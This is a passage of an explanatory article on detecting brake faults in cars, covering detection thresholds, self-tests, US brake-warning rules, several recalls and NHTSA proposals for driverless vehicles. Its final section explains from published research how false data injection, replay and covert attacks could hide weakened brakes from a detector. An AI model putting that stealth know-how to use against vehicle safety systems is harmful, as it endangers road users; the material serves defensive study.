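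*Methods in Vehicle Mass and Road Grade Estimation* (Kidambi, Harne and colleagues, 2014), a study by the University of Michigan and Ford, compared four such methods. None was in widespread use at the time. The study is too old to show what current cars do, but the basic arithmetic has not changed.

### Choosing the alarm threshold

Even with separate estimates, some error remains. Suppose that in a stop at 3 m/s² the mass is typically uncertain by 5%, the slope by one percentage point and the pads' friction by 10%. These cause deceleration errors of about 0.15, 0.1 and 0.3 m/s² respectively. If the errors are independent, their combined standard deviation is 0.35 m/s², mostly from friction, which varies with temperature, speed and moisture.

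Designers usually set the threshold as a multiple of this standard deviation. *Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems* (2026) gives false-alarm rates of 4.6% for two standard deviations, 0.3% for three and 0.01% for four. It also gives "detection probabilities" of 95.4% for two and 99.7% for three, but these are the shares of healthy readings that stay below the threshold. The chance of detecting a fault depends on the fault's size. The table applies the three thresholds to the example, for a car that brakes 100 times a day.

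| Threshold | False alarms | Chance per stop of detecting a one-sixth loss | Chance per stop of detecting a one-half loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 m/s² | About 5 a day | 28% | 99% |
| 1.05 m/s² | One every 3 days | 6% | 90% |
| 1.4 m/s² | One every 100 days | 0.5% | 61% |

A lost circuit should therefore be detectable within a few stops, even with the highest threshold. A one-sixth loss is much harder to detect. Averaging over many stops removes most of the slope error, but errors in mass and friction tend to stay the same throughout a trip, so averaging does little to reduce them.

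Comparing the car's braking with its own past performance works better for sudden faults than for gradual deterioration, because the baseline may shift along with a gradual fault. If the brake pressure needed for a given deceleration rises by 20% overnight and the car's mass has not changed, the brakes have changed.

### Parts that everyday driving never tests

These calculations can check a part only during a stop that uses it. Gentle braking shows that the system can build 20 or 30 bar, but in the example a full stop at 8 m/s² needs about 80 bar. A hose that bulges or a seal that leaks only at high pressure can therefore go undetected in ordinary stops.

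Electric cars make this problem worse, because regenerative braking uses the motor as a generator to slow the car. If the motor can slow the car at 2 m/s², a careful driver may hardly use the friction brakes except at very low speed. The car's total deceleration then gives almost no information about the condition of the pads and discs.

*Effect of Regenerative Braking on Foundation Brake Performance* (Antanaitis, 2010) examined how regenerative braking affects friction brakes, when little research had been published on the subject. It discusses corrosion, wear while the brakes are off, and changed friction levels. According to *Friction instabilities on corroded surfaces of automotive brake materials* (2022), rust accumulates because rarely used brakes no longer wear their friction surfaces clean, and it can significantly disturb braking. Rare use can therefore degrade the brakes that have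 to take over in an emergency.

Stops that mix regenerative and friction braking are also a poor test. Suppose a stop needs 4,500 N, of which the motor should supply 4,000 N and the friction brakes 500 N. If the motor delivers 5% less than the computer assumes, the missing 200 N looks like a 40% loss of force from the friction brakes. Turning regeneration off during an occasional gentle stop gives a cleaner test and scrapes off some rust.

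The interval between tests largely determines how many cars carry a hidden fault. A fault that arises at a random moment stays hidden for half the interval on average. If 1% of a million cars develop a certain fault each year and only an annual inspection reveals it, about 5,000 cars have it at any time. With a test every morning, the number drops to about 14, if the test catches every case and owners have their cars repaired at once.

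### Self-tests and second channels

A start-up test can exercise some of these parts before the car moves, but it may not cover every fault. In 2019, *Research on Fault Diagnosis of Hydraulic Oil Leakage in the ABS* described the anti-lock system's self-test as able to find electrical faults, such as an open or short circuit, but not a stuck valve or a fluid leak. A valve whose coil has the right electrical resistance passes such a test even if dirt keeps the valve from moving. The researchers monitored sound, vibration and pressure on an indoor rig to find the mechanical faults.

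Newer designs test whether pressure builds. In the Chinese patent application *CN 121973739 A*, the backup brake unit runs its motor for a preset number of turns when the car powers up. If the pressure rises by less than the minimum required for level 3 driving, the unit outputs a fault signal. A second application, *CN 121973748 A*, uses the booster piston's travel and the estimated air content of the fluid to detect faults. Too small a change in travel indicates that a supply valve has failed to close, and a sharp rise in air content indicates an empty reservoir. If the air content rises sharply, the system switches off its power assistance and leaves the driver with mechanical braking. Patent applications show how a test could work, but they don't show that any car on the road uses it or how often it fails.

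No test on a stationary car can measure the friction that will slow it on the road, because the discs have to be turning. A driverless car could add a short braking test at low speed before it joins traffic. This would test the pads, but not at full pressure and high temperature together.

*Winning Through Simplicity* (2024) describes a start-up check for the emergency brake of a driverless car built for Formula Student, a student racing competition. The brake has two independent circuits, one for the front and one for the rear, each with its own compressed air and hydraulics. In a simulation of the air circuits, the check found every modelled failure of a single component and most combinations of up to three. There were too many combinations to test them all, and the simulation covered only the failures that the team thought to model.

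A second channel keeps the car braking when the first one fails. In most current brake-by-wire systems, valves separate the pedal from the brakes during normal operation. If the power fails, the valves open and reconnect the pedal to the calipers through the brake fluid, which is why *Concept of an Electromechanical Brake-By-Wire System* (2025) calls the design fail-safe. This fallback only works if a driver presses the pedal, so it can't stop a driverless car. *Research on Pressure Control Methods for a Dual-Source Electro-Hydraulic Brake System* (2025) describes a system that instead pairs a main unit with a redundant one that has its own source of hydraulic pressure.

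Redundancy also makes faults harder to notice. If the backup takes over smoothly, the car brakes as before but has no backup left. A self-test therefore must test each channel separately, because a test of both together passes if either works.

### Cross-checking the sensors

Two sensors measuring the same quantity can show that one is wrong, but not which one. Different types of sensor are less likely to fail in the same way, so *Next-Generation Pedal* combines an angle sensor with a force sensor in a brake-by-wire pedal.

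An electromechanical brake clamps the pads with an electric motor, without fluid, and provides three related measurements at each wheel. The motor current indicates the motor's torque, the motor position indicates how far the pads are compressed, and a force sensor measures the clamping force. If current and position both imply 18 kN but the force sensor reads 15 kN, the force sensor is most likely the faulty one. *Sensor Fault Diagnosis for EMB using Parity Space Approach* (2012) used residuals, which measure disagreement among the three sensors, to detect and locate a faulty one, and tested them in simulation.

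The three values are not perfectly interchangeable, because friction in the gears means that the same current can correspond to different forces while the brake tightens and while it releases. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning Digital Twin of Electro-Mechanical Brakes* (2026) notes that estimates of the clamping force still have accuracy gaps when the brake is changing state. In *Actuator-to-Vehicle Joint Estimation of Clamping Force for Sensorless Control*, Xing, Zhou and colleagues (2025) combined data from the brake motor with data on the vehicle's motion. In simulation, this cut the error by more than 28% compared with a conventional motor-only estimate. This relative improvement does not show whether the remaining error is small enough to reveal a one-sixth loss, and even a perfect estimate of the clamping force would leave the friction of the pads unknown.

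### What fault detectors have achieved

Residual-based brake diagnosis, which compares estimated and measured signals, has existed for at least two decades. Park, Kang and colleagues tested it on a real vehicle with electro-hydraulic brakes in *A Control and Fault Diagnosis Method* (2005). Their system located the fault, then either reconfigured the brakes or warned that a function was lost.

In *Enhanced Anomaly Detection in Automotive Systems Using SAAD*, Goina, Hogea and Maties (2024) tested two methods for detecting underbraking, in which a car brakes less than it should, on a bench that connects a real vehicle computer to a simulated car. One method flagged samples containing several rare sensor values, and the other was a neural network. Alone, the methods classified 72.1% and 71.5% of samples correctly. Combining them, so that the rare-value method can override the network when the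 network's confidence is low, raised accuracy to 88.3%.

The combined method also had an F1 score of 0.921, a measure that combines the share of faults caught with the share of alarms that are correct. If the score refers to the faulty samples, as is usual, it and the accuracy together imply that 68 to 80% of the samples were faulty. A detector that called every sample faulty would therefore have been right 68 to 80% of the time, so neither method was clearly useful alone. The combination was better, but its accuracy does not carry over to the road, where the brakes are healthy at nearly every stop and false alarms matter far more.

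Some evidence from real cars suggests that software can detect gradual wear. Khemani and Qureshi (2026), in *AI-Driven Predictive Maintenance with Environmental Context Integration for Connected Vehicles*, recorded 992 trips by five cars in India, Germany and Brazil. Their software detected all six services made necessary by wear to brake pads and other parts, with an average error of 12 days. With only six cases, the true detection rate could be as low as 61% (at 95% confidence). Khemani and Qureshi also point out that they identified the services from jumps in the same wear values that the software used as input, so the test was partly circular. An error of 12 days is acceptable for planning a pad change, but accuracy measured in days doesn't help with a sudden failure such as a burst hose.

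The clearest example of the trade-off comes from wind turbines. *Fault Detection under Uncertainty* (2026) tested residuals on simulated turbines, with thresholds that allow for errors in the model. The false-alarm rate was only about 0.08%, but the detector missed three of nine faults. One stayed within the residual's normal variation, and another was short and small. The paper concludes that this miss rate limits the method's use as the only detector in a safety-critical system. If the same false-alarm rate applied to each stop, a car that brakes 100 times a day would give a false alarm about every 12 days, which is too often for most drivers to take the alarms seriously.

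### The Ram recall: a released pedal that looked pressed

A healthy brake system can also look abnormal. In November 2026, Chrysler recalled 82,843 Ram 1500 Classic pickup trucks because of a software fault in the anti-lock brake module. Potter's *Chrysler Recalls 82,843 Ram 1500 Trucks Over Brake Software Bug* explains, based on the recall report, that the pedal and its position sensor drift over time and the software failed to adapt correctly.

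Suppose, as a simplified example, that the software treats any reading above 2% of full travel as a pressed pedal. If the released pedal drifts to 3% and the software keeps its old zero point, it registers the pedal as constantly pressed. In the trucks, the brake lights could come on with nobody touching the pedal, and the driver could shift out of Park without pressing it. Eventually, driver-assistance features such as stability control and forward collision warning could stop working, although nothing was wrong with the features themselves. The reported effects do not include a loss of hydraulic braking.

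The trucks left the factory between September 2022 and October 2024, but the manufacturer's safety office learned of the problem only in February 2026, from seven owner complaints about one commercial fleet. By 21 October it had counted 6,001 warranty claims and one possibly related crash, with no injuries. The claims equal about 7% of the recalled trucks, though some trucks may have had more than one claim. NHTSA said the fault could raise the risk of a crash (Mion, 2026, *Stellantis recalls 82,000 Ram trucks over anti-lock brake software bug*). Dealers will install corrected software without replacing any parts.

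The software has to adjust its zero point neither too slowly nor too quickly. If it adjusts too quickly, it could start to treat a foot resting lightly on the pedal as "released" and then miss gentle braking. Comparing the pedal reading with other sensors would help distinguish a resting foot from a wrong reading. If the pedal appears pressed for an hour while the brake pressure stays at zero and the car accelerates normally, the pedal reading is almost certainly wrong.

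## Making sure a brake fault is reported to someone who can act

Information about a brake fault passes through several steps before it reaches a driver or an ADS. If any step fails, the dashboard can look the same as it would with no fault.

### From a sensor reading to a response

Suppose brake fluid is slowly leaking. A sensor measures the level in the reservoir, and the brake control module compares the reading with a threshold. Fluid sloshes in bends, so the module typically waits until the reading has stayed low for several seconds before it registers a fault and stores a trouble code, which a mechanic can read later with a diagnostic tool. A separate setting determines whether the code also triggers a warning. If it does, the module sends a message over the in-vehicle network, and the instrument panel turns on a warning light, sometimes with a text message or a chime. The driver then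 has to notice the warning, understand it and stop.

| Step | How it can fail | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The software uses the wrong limit | No code and no lamp |
| Waiting time | It is too long for a fast leak | The lamp lights after the pedal has gone soft |
| Trouble code | The designers meant it only for the workshop | A diagnostic tool shows the fault, but the dashboard doesn't |
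| Network message | It never reaches the instrument panel | The module holds a code, but the lamp stays dark |
| Telltale | The lamp or display is defective | The panel receives the warning but cannot show it |
| Response | Nobody notices or understands the lamp | The car drives on as before |

An unlit brake warning lamp can mean either that the brakes are healthy or that the warning has failed. Designers can reduce this ambiguity by having the brake module send its status several times a second and the panel light the lamp if the messages stop. This reveals a dead module or a broken wire, but not a module that keeps reporting a healthy fluid level because its threshold is wrong.

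Tyre-pressure systems can have the same problem. According to KSL's *Stellantis to recall over 200,000 Jeep vehicles in US*, a software error in 201,976 Jeeps may cause the system to miss low pressure or fail to light the warning lamp. The driver cannot tell these two failures apart.

### What the US standard requires of the lamp

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 135 covers the brakes of cars and light trucks up to 3,500 kg. It requires at least one visual brake warning in clear view of the driver. eCFR's *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems* lists seven conditions that must light it. One is that the parking brake is on. The table compares the other six with faults that the list leaves out.

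| Condition | Does FMVSS 135 require a warning light? |
|---|---|
| Fluid leak | Yes, once the fluid level or pressure passes a set limit |
| Electrical failure in the anti-lock system | Yes |
| Failed control circuit in a by-wire system | Yes |
| Lost power supply to electrically operated brakes | Yes |
| Failed regenerative braking | Yes, if it is part of the main brake system |
| Worn linings | Only if the manufacturer chose a warning light over a sound or a visual inspection |
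| Stuck anti-lock valve | Not named, since the requirement covers only electrical failures |
| Lost power assistance | Not named, though a fault that also disables the anti-lock system electrically must light the lamp |
| Overheated or contaminated pads | Not named |

The manufacturer chooses one of three measurements to detect a leak. If it chooses fluid level, the lamp must light when the fluid in any reservoir compartment falls below a quarter of the compartment's capacity, or below the manufacturer's own safe level if that is higher. The other two options are a pressure difference of 15 bar between the failed circuit and the intact one, and a drop in a powered brake unit's supply pressure to half its normal value.

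The choice affects how early the driver learns of a fault. In the example car from the previous section, 30 bar in both circuits produced a deceleration of 3 m/s². If the circuits contribute equally, 15 bar in one produces only about 0.75 m/s², so comparing pressures would reveal a dead circuit at almost any stop. But a slowly leaking circuit can still build full pressure until its fluid runs out, so the pressures match and the lamp stays off. A level sensor could have given days of warning.

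In cars with two separate brake circuits, which the standard calls a split system, manufacturers may use a single red lamp labeled "Brake" for all seven conditions. A driver may therefore mistake a leak warning for a sign that the parking brake has not fully released. Only cars without a split system need an audible alarm and the words "STOP—BRAKE FAILURE".

The standard also requires a way of checking the lamp, usually by lighting it when the driver switches on the ignition. This check tests only the lamp, so a module with the wrong threshold will still pass it.

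### A late warning in 449,671 GM vehicles

General Motors (GM) found such an error in its own pickups and SUVs, including the Chevrolet Silverado and Tahoe and the Cadillac Escalade, and described it in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V-674* (2024). On 18 April 2024, an engineer told the company's internal safety programme that the required telltale had stayed dark when testers deliberately made the brakes leak fluid. GM opened an investigation 12 days later and decided on 5 September to recall the vehicles.

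The cause was a mismatch between the brake module's software and its calibration, the separate set of values that adapts the software to a particular vehicle model. For example, if the software reads the fluid threshold from one location and the calibration stores it in another, the module may compare the fluid level with an unrelated number. GM did not specify which value was wrong. It estimated that all 449,671 recalled vehicles had the defect, which is typical of software because every copy contains the same error. A second module with the same files would also have missed the leak.

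Although NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V674* (2026) calls the warning "inoperative", GM stated in the original recall report that a red brake telltale "will appear before total loss of brake fluid occurs". The lamp therefore did light, but later than the law requires. Presumably the engineer saw no light at the legal limit. GM did not give the fluid level at which the lamp came on, so the length of the delay is unknown.

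The delay matters more when the leak is slow. Suppose a compartment holds 160 ml and loses 5 ml a day. A lamp that lights at the legal minimum of 40 ml leaves eight days before the compartment is empty, while one that lights at 10 ml leaves two. If a hose bursts, the fluid may be gone after a few presses of the pedal, so the delay makes little difference.

GM acknowledged that the pedal may get worse before the lamp lights, but said that leaking vehicles still meet the standard's stopping-distance requirements. That is only mildly reassuring, because FMVSS 135 allows 70 m for a normal stop from 100 km/h but 168 m after a hydraulic circuit has failed. The car in the opening example, which needed 96 m with one circuit, would have passed that test. Fortune's *GM is recalling nearly half a million SUVs and pickups* (2024) reports NHTSA's warning that people may keep driving with low fluid and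 reduced braking.

GM knew of no crashes or injuries, but that is a poor measure of the danger because the defect has no effect until a second fault, a leak, occurs. Owners of the recalled Ram pickups could see symptoms, but a GM owner whose hoses did not leak would never have noticed anything. GM began building affected vehicles in August 2022, about 20 months before the engineer's report, and continued until late July 2024.

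The repair is a software update, which some vehicles can download. General Motors' dealer bulletin, *Failed Brake Fluid Leak Detection* (2024), allows 0.3 hours of labour for it and requires no parts. More than half of the vehicles had the update by the first quarterly report in January 2025. By April 2026 the total was 397,889, or 88%, but only 9,603 of those were updated in the latest quarter, and about 51,700 vehicles still lacked it. Their owners cannot rely on the warning lamp to light on time, so an occasional look at the brake fluid reservoir is worthwhile until they have the update.

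### Warnings that arrive with the failure

Another GM system, eBoost, provides electric brake assistance in models such as the Cadillac Lyriq and the Chevrolet Equinox EV. Its warnings evidently work, but they may come too late to help. NHTSA opened an inquiry in April 2024 after Lyriq owners complained of a hard pedal followed by a "Brake System Failure" message, either at start-up or on the road. On 21 August 2026 the agency moved to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage, and widened the inquiry to an estimated 1,164,820 vehicles, including Honda and Acura models that GM built.

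GM attributes the cases it investigated to a broken spindle in the booster. In its account, the anti-lock, stability and traction functions keep working until the vehicle stops completely, then fail together with the brake assistance. The module stores one of three trouble codes, which sets off a chime, a "Service Brake System" message and several lamps. The vehicle also limits its speed to 70 km/h. The warning therefore reaches the driver while the vehicle is stationary, before the brakes are next needed.

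Some drivers instead report that they lost brake assistance immediately. If this happens during braking, the warning comes at the same time as the emergency. A driver at 100 km/h who takes one second to realise that the pedal needs far more force travels 28 m in that time. NHTSA says these reports are inconsistent with GM's account of a spindle failure and cites them as a reason for further analysis. It has not yet established whether there is a second kind of failure or whether some drivers misremember the order of events.

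After removing duplicates, NHTSA counts 745 incidents, including 22 reports of crashes or fires. It counts six people injured and no deaths. The figures are too uncertain to give a failure rate because the inquiry began with one model and added the others later. But they show that people report harm even where the system is meant to give a full set of warnings.

A smaller Jeep recall follows the same pattern. In June 2026, Chrysler recalled 11,980 Grand Wagoneers whose brake software may switch off stability control, electronic brake assistance or both. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V414* (2026), Chrysler describes the warning as "None prior to failure". After the failure, several lamps may light.

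In the newest case, NHTSA announced on 3 December 2026 that it was reviewing a petition about failures of the electric brake booster in about 261,685 Jeep Grand Cherokees from the 2023 model year, according to Boursorama's *La NHTSA ouvre une enquête sur un défaut* (2026). A petition is a request for an investigation, so the review does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 262,000 Jeep SUVs face federal review over potential brake assist failure*, adds that the review includes the longer Grand Cherokee L and relates to complaints. Neither summary states whether drivers received a warning.

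*2023 Jeep Grand Cherokee L brakes problems*, a collection of complaints to NHTSA, includes one owner's report of a brake failure in July 2025. The driver was travelling at about 65 mph (105 km/h) when the pedal went to the floor and the car did not brake. Messages about the parking brake, anti-lock system and stability control appeared at the same moment. This is one account, with no known connection to the petition. The underlying fault may be different, because the eBoost complaints describe a hard pedal, not one that sinks to the floor.

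### A warning for passengers without a pedal

The eBoost inquiry also covers the Cruise Origin, a driverless shuttle that GM's subsidiary Cruise designed without a steering wheel or pedals. FMVSS 135, which dates from 1995, does not fit the Origin because it was written for vehicles with a driver and requires a foot pedal.

On 26 June 2026, NHTSA proposed ending the requirement for manual brake controls, but only for vehicles that no human will ever drive, as it explains in *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*. The stopping distances would stay the same. NHTSA argues that the change would remove unnecessary costs without making vehicles less safe. The law firm Sidley Austin gives another reason in *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*: a passenger who pressed a pedal by accident could override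 the ADS.

NHTSA's proposal would require the brake telltale to be visible from every seat. According to the law firm Sidley, NHTSA tentatively concluded that passengers need the information to decide whether and how to use the vehicle. NHTSA would drop the telltale for an applied parking brake, on the grounds that the ADS monitors the parking brake anyway. *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the law firm Crowell, reports that NHTSA also asked commenters whether app notifications or other alerts inside the vehicle would work better.

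An app can warn passengers before they get in, when they can still choose another vehicle. A lamp works without a phone and reaches everyone on board. Neither helps when the vehicle is travelling empty between passengers.

The proposal also requires that systems on board the vehicle be able to activate the brakes, so a design in which the braking signal can only come from outside would not comply. A lost radio connection therefore could not by itself leave the vehicle without a way to brake. Since nobody presses a pedal, testers would measure the stopping distance from the moment the ADS transmits its electronic command. At 100 km/h, a delay of 0.1 seconds between the command and the first braking force would add 2.8 m to the measured distance. The time the ADS takes to recognise an obstacle would not count, just as a human driver's reaction time does not count today.

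Vehicles with both an ADS and manual controls would remain under the existing rules. A robotaxi with a steering wheel would therefore need a telltale visible from the driver's seat, even when its only passengers sit in the back. The proposed right to see the warning would depend on whether the vehicle has manual controls, even if nobody is using them.

NHTSA reports that it extended the comment period by 30 days at the request of the law firm Varnum. On 26 August, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), which represents licensing and police authorities in the United States and Canada, objected to the plan. AAMVA (2026) wants NHTSA to keep manual brakes for passengers and emergency crews, who have long used a vehicle's own controls to move or secure it. It considers manual brakes especially important when the vehicle is out of operation. It agrees that remote commands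 should not be the only way to brake, and wants remote operators to hold proper driving credentials.

AAMVA's other objection is that firm rules for stop controls should come before NHTSA allows manufacturers to remove the pedal. Passengers may get a separate control for asking the vehicle to stop, but NHTSA is "taking no position at this time" on how that should work or how the ADS should respond. For now, NHTSA intends to rely on its power to pursue defects, and later on performance standards for automated driving.

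The objection is strongest for a fault that appears during a trip. A passenger who sees the red lamp before departure can get out, but at 100 km/h can at most ask the ADS to stop, and the ADS will use the faulty brakes to do so. A mechanical pedal would help if the fault were in the electronics and the pedal had its own hydraulic connection. It would add little if the pedal and the ADS both relied on a leaking hydraulic circuit. If the wrong person used it, the pedal would also create the risk that NHTSA wants to remove. AAMVA's case for emergency crews depends less on the type of fault, because they may need to control a vehicle whose ADS has stopped working altogether.

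### What the ADS needs to know

In a driverless vehicle, the warning has to reach the ADS. A copy of the lamp signal is not enough, because "brake fault" could mean a worn lining, which allows the trip to continue, or the loss of half the braking force.

The most useful value to report is the deceleration the brakes can still deliver. Stopping distance rises with the square of speed, so a car that can brake at only 4 m/s² instead of 8 must travel at 71 km/h rather than 100 to stop within the same 48 m. If the ADS is still set for 8 m/s², it will follow the vehicle ahead too closely and brake too late, even though it detects the road correctly. GM's limit of 70 km/h for eBoost faults is close to this speed, but a fixed limit suits only one degree of damage.

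The ADS also needs to know whether a backup is still available. The available deceleration alone would not show this, because a car running on its redundant brake unit may still reach the full 8 m/s². Each status message should carry a timestamp or counter so that the ADS can recognise an old message and treat a missing one as a fault.

The changes that Sidley and Crowell describe cover the warning lamp for occupants and the command from the ADS to the brakes, but they do not require the brake system to report a fault to the ADS. Manufacturers have strong reasons to provide such a report, and the parking-brake exception already assumes that the ADS monitors part of the system. Under these changes, however, a vehicle could satisfy the telltale rule by lighting a lamp in an empty vehicle while its ADS continued to plan for full braking.

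The rule would not test the response either. NHTSA states that the proposal does not address whether an ADS brakes appropriately in a given situation, and the agency is developing separate performance requirements for that.

### Warning drivers that automatic braking has failed

A driver can also lose automatic emergency braking (AEB) without noticing, because the brake pedal still works normally and months may pass before AEB is needed. A warning therefore matters more for AEB than for any other function described here.

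On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed changes to FMVSS 127, the standard for AEB and forward collision warning. The changes include procedures to check that an AEB system can detect its own malfunction and alert the driver, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The GM recall is a good argument for a practical test like this. A review of the design documents might have found a threshold, a code and a working lamp, but the forced leak showed that they did not work together.

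The same proposal would move the compliance deadline for major manufacturers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and for small manufacturers and companies that complete or alter vehicles from 2030 to 2032. NHTSA says the delay is needed because AEB technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Its preliminary tests of model year 2025 vehicles found that they could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. The standard requires AEB to work at up to 90 mph (145 km/h). NHTSA is also asking for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking, which are relevant to the trade-off between reacting to ghosts and missing real obstacles.

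The delay would postpone the date by which every new vehicle must meet the federal performance requirements, including the malfunction checks. Buyers would still be able to get AEB, since almost all new light vehicles already have it. Even once the checks apply, testing a car with a disconnected sensor or a failed component would not show how it responds to a forged return, because the radar is still working when it receives one and its self-diagnosis may find no fault.

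## Detecting a brake fault that someone is hiding

The brake checks described so far assume that wrong readings are accidental. A worn pad reduces braking force but does not alter the accelerometer, so the lost force shows up in the deceleration residual, the difference between measured and predicted deceleration. Someone who can change the measured value can make it match the prediction without repairing the brakes, and a check that relies on the residual will then miss the fault.

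### What the detector receives

We can model this with three numbers: the deceleration the controller commands, the car's true deceleration, and the deceleration a sensor reports over the in-vehicle network. The true deceleration equals the commanded one if the brakes are healthy. The detector receives only the commanded and reported values, and subtracts one from the other.

False data injection replaces true sensor or command values with false ones. Suppose the brakes have lost half their force and the controller requests a deceleration of 3 m/s². The car slows at 1.5 m/s², but if an attacker adds 1.5 m/s² to the reported deceleration, the residual (the difference between the requested and reported values) is zero.

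A replay attack is false data injection that uses recordings of normal operation. The attacker records the reports from a stop with healthy brakes and sends them again when the brakes are weak. *Secure control against replay attacks* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2009) compares this to intruders playing back old security video. The Stuxnet worm used a replay attack at a uranium enrichment plant in Iran in 2010. It recorded 21 seconds of sensor values before each attack, then repeated them in a loop while the centrifuges ran fast enough to destroy themselves, according to *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016).

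In a covert attack, the attacker changes the braking command and hides the effect by altering the reported deceleration. For example, the attacker lowers a command of 3 m/s² to 1 m/s² on its way to the brakes and adds the missing 2 m/s² to the report. The brakes may be working properly.

The table compares these cases, leaving out noise. All values are in m/s².

| Case | Command | True deceleration | Reported deceleration | Residual |
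|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy brakes | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Half-strength brakes, no attack | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Half-strength brakes, false data injection | 3.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Half-strength brakes, replay of a 3.0 stop | 3.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0 |
| The same replay during a harder stop | 5.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | −2.0 |
| Covert attack | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| The same covert attack during a harder stop | 5.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 0 |

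A replay becomes detectable when the controller requests something that the recording does not contain. A covert attack still works in that case because the attacker adds and subtracts the same amount whatever the command is.

Real readings fluctuate, so an attacker doesn't have to keep the residual at exactly zero. A stealthy attack keeps a detector's alarm rate near normal. With the standard deviation of 0.35 m/s² and the threshold of 0.7 m/s² used earlier, healthy brakes set off an alarm in 4.6% of stops. A constant error of 0.1 m/s² raises this to 5.4%, a change that would take thousands of stops to confirm. An error of 0.35 m/s² raises it to 16%, which is much easier to notice.

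In *False data injection attacks in control systems*, Mo and Sinopoli (2010) assume that the attacker must design the false readings carefully to get past a failure detector. Lowering the detector's threshold makes this harder. But it causes more false alarms, as Ghafouri and Koutsoukos (2016) point out for cars that cross a junction under computer control, in *Resilient Supervisory Control of Autonomous Intersections in the Presence of Sensor Attacks*.

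### When no detector can find the attack

Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the general condition. An attack is undetectable if the readings could also have come from normal operation:

y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) at every time t

Suppose the car is in state x₁ (its speed and similar quantities) when the attack begins, and the attacker's interference u leads to the readings y that reach the detector. If a different starting state x₂ would have produced the same y with no interference, the detector receives identical data in both cases, and no software can tell them apart from that data.

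The condition must hold at every moment, which makes it harder to meet than it looks. Suppose an attacker raises the reported deceleration from 1.5 to 3 m/s² but leaves the speed reading alone. Each value is plausible by itself, but after two seconds the speed reading has dropped by only 3 m/s, when the reported deceleration implies 6 m/s. Pasqualetti and colleagues show that a detector that checks how readings relate over time is harder to deceive than one that checks each moment separately.

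This analysis assumes a linear system without noise and an attacker who knows everything about it. Noise helps the attacker, because false values that resemble it can go undetected. An unknown load also helps. If the detector can't tell a one-sixth loss of braking force from a 20% increase in weight, an attacker who weakens the brakes by that amount doesn't need to falsify any readings.

*A Decoupled Feedback Structure for Covertly Appropriating Networked Control Systems* (Smith, 2011) describes the covert attack and simulates it on an irrigation canal. The attacker held the water 10 cm below the level the controller measured. The largest sign of the attack was a 3 cm error in a second canal's reading, which lasted ten minutes after the attack began. The attacker needed a model of the canals but no knowledge of the controller.

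Smith notes that the attacker's model need not be perfect. For example, if the brake pads have 10% less friction than the attacker assumes, lowering the braking command by 2 m/s² reduces the deceleration by only 1.8 m/s². The attacker still adds 2 m/s² to the reported deceleration, making it 0.2 m/s² too high, which is well within the normal variation of 0.35 m/s².

*A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system and which signals they can read and alter. Applying this classification to the braking model gives the following requirements.

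| Attack | Knowledge | Access |
|---|---|---|
| False data injection | What a normal report looks like for the current command | Alter the report |
| Replay | No model of the brakes, but a recording that fits the current stop | Read the report beforehand and replace it later |
| Covert | How deceleration responds to the command | Alter both the command and the report |

The replay row applies when the brakes are already weak. To weaken them during the replay, an attacker must also be able to alter the command or the brakes.

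The condition covers only the readings that the detector uses. If these include an accelerometer that the attacker cannot alter, its true reading of 1.5 m/s² must also fit normal operation for the attack to stay undetectable. That reading does not fit a command of 3 m/s² when the load and slope are known, so including the accelerometer makes an otherwise undetectable attack obvious.

### What researchers have done to vehicles

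In an early brake example from 2013, Shoukry, Martin and colleagues falsified the reading of a real Mazda wheel-speed sensor without altering the sensor or its wiring (*Noninvasive Spoofing Attacks For Anti-lock Braking Systems*). On the test bench, a motor turned the toothed ring that the sensor reads, and a second sensor recorded the true speed. The falsified reading followed the researchers' chosen speed almost exactly. A simpler version of the attack disturbed the reading but could not control it.

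The effect on a car was tested in simulation, where a driver braked on ice while the anti-lock computer received a false speed of zero for the right rear wheel. The computer therefore did not brake that wheel, and the car slid off the road. The bench test used an older type of sensor, and the attack required equipment within millimetres of it, so the test provides little evidence about how easily someone could attack a current car. This attack also motivated PyCRA, the test described earlier in which a sensor briefly stops transmitting.

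In a simulation in *CyFence* (2025), early detection prevented most of the extra stopping distance caused by an attack on an anti-lock brake controller. Without a defence, the attack lengthened a stop by 27.81 m. When the defence detected the attack after 0.176 seconds and restored normal control, the stop was only 0.99 m longer. With a different setting, the same attack added 0.76 m without a defence, so interference with the anti-lock function is not always dangerous.

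Researchers have also interfered with the brakes of real cars. One group sent arbitrary brake messages to a 2009 Chevrolet Impala, and Miller and Valasek later gained control of a Jeep Cherokee's brakes, steering and acceleration through its multimedia system (Nowdehi, Aoudi and colleagues, *CASAD*, 2019). On *HackCar* (2024), a low-cost test platform, false messages override the emergency braking function. These demonstrations show that an attacker can interfere with braking, but none of them hid weak braking from a check of the car's deceleration. None of the works discussed here demonstrates that on a real car.

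The closest analysis of hidden attacks on a vehicle's motion, from April 2026, concerns steering. In *Stealthy Cyber-Attacks on Vehicle Lateral Dynamics*, Eslami, Yu and Pirani (2026) simulated a hatchback at about 60 km/h. In the replay attack, they recorded ten seconds of readings and repeated them while altering the steering, so the controller received normal-looking data although the car was no longer moving as intended. The covert attack was nearly as well hidden, but it left a small trace because the attacker's linear model did not fully match the simulated car.

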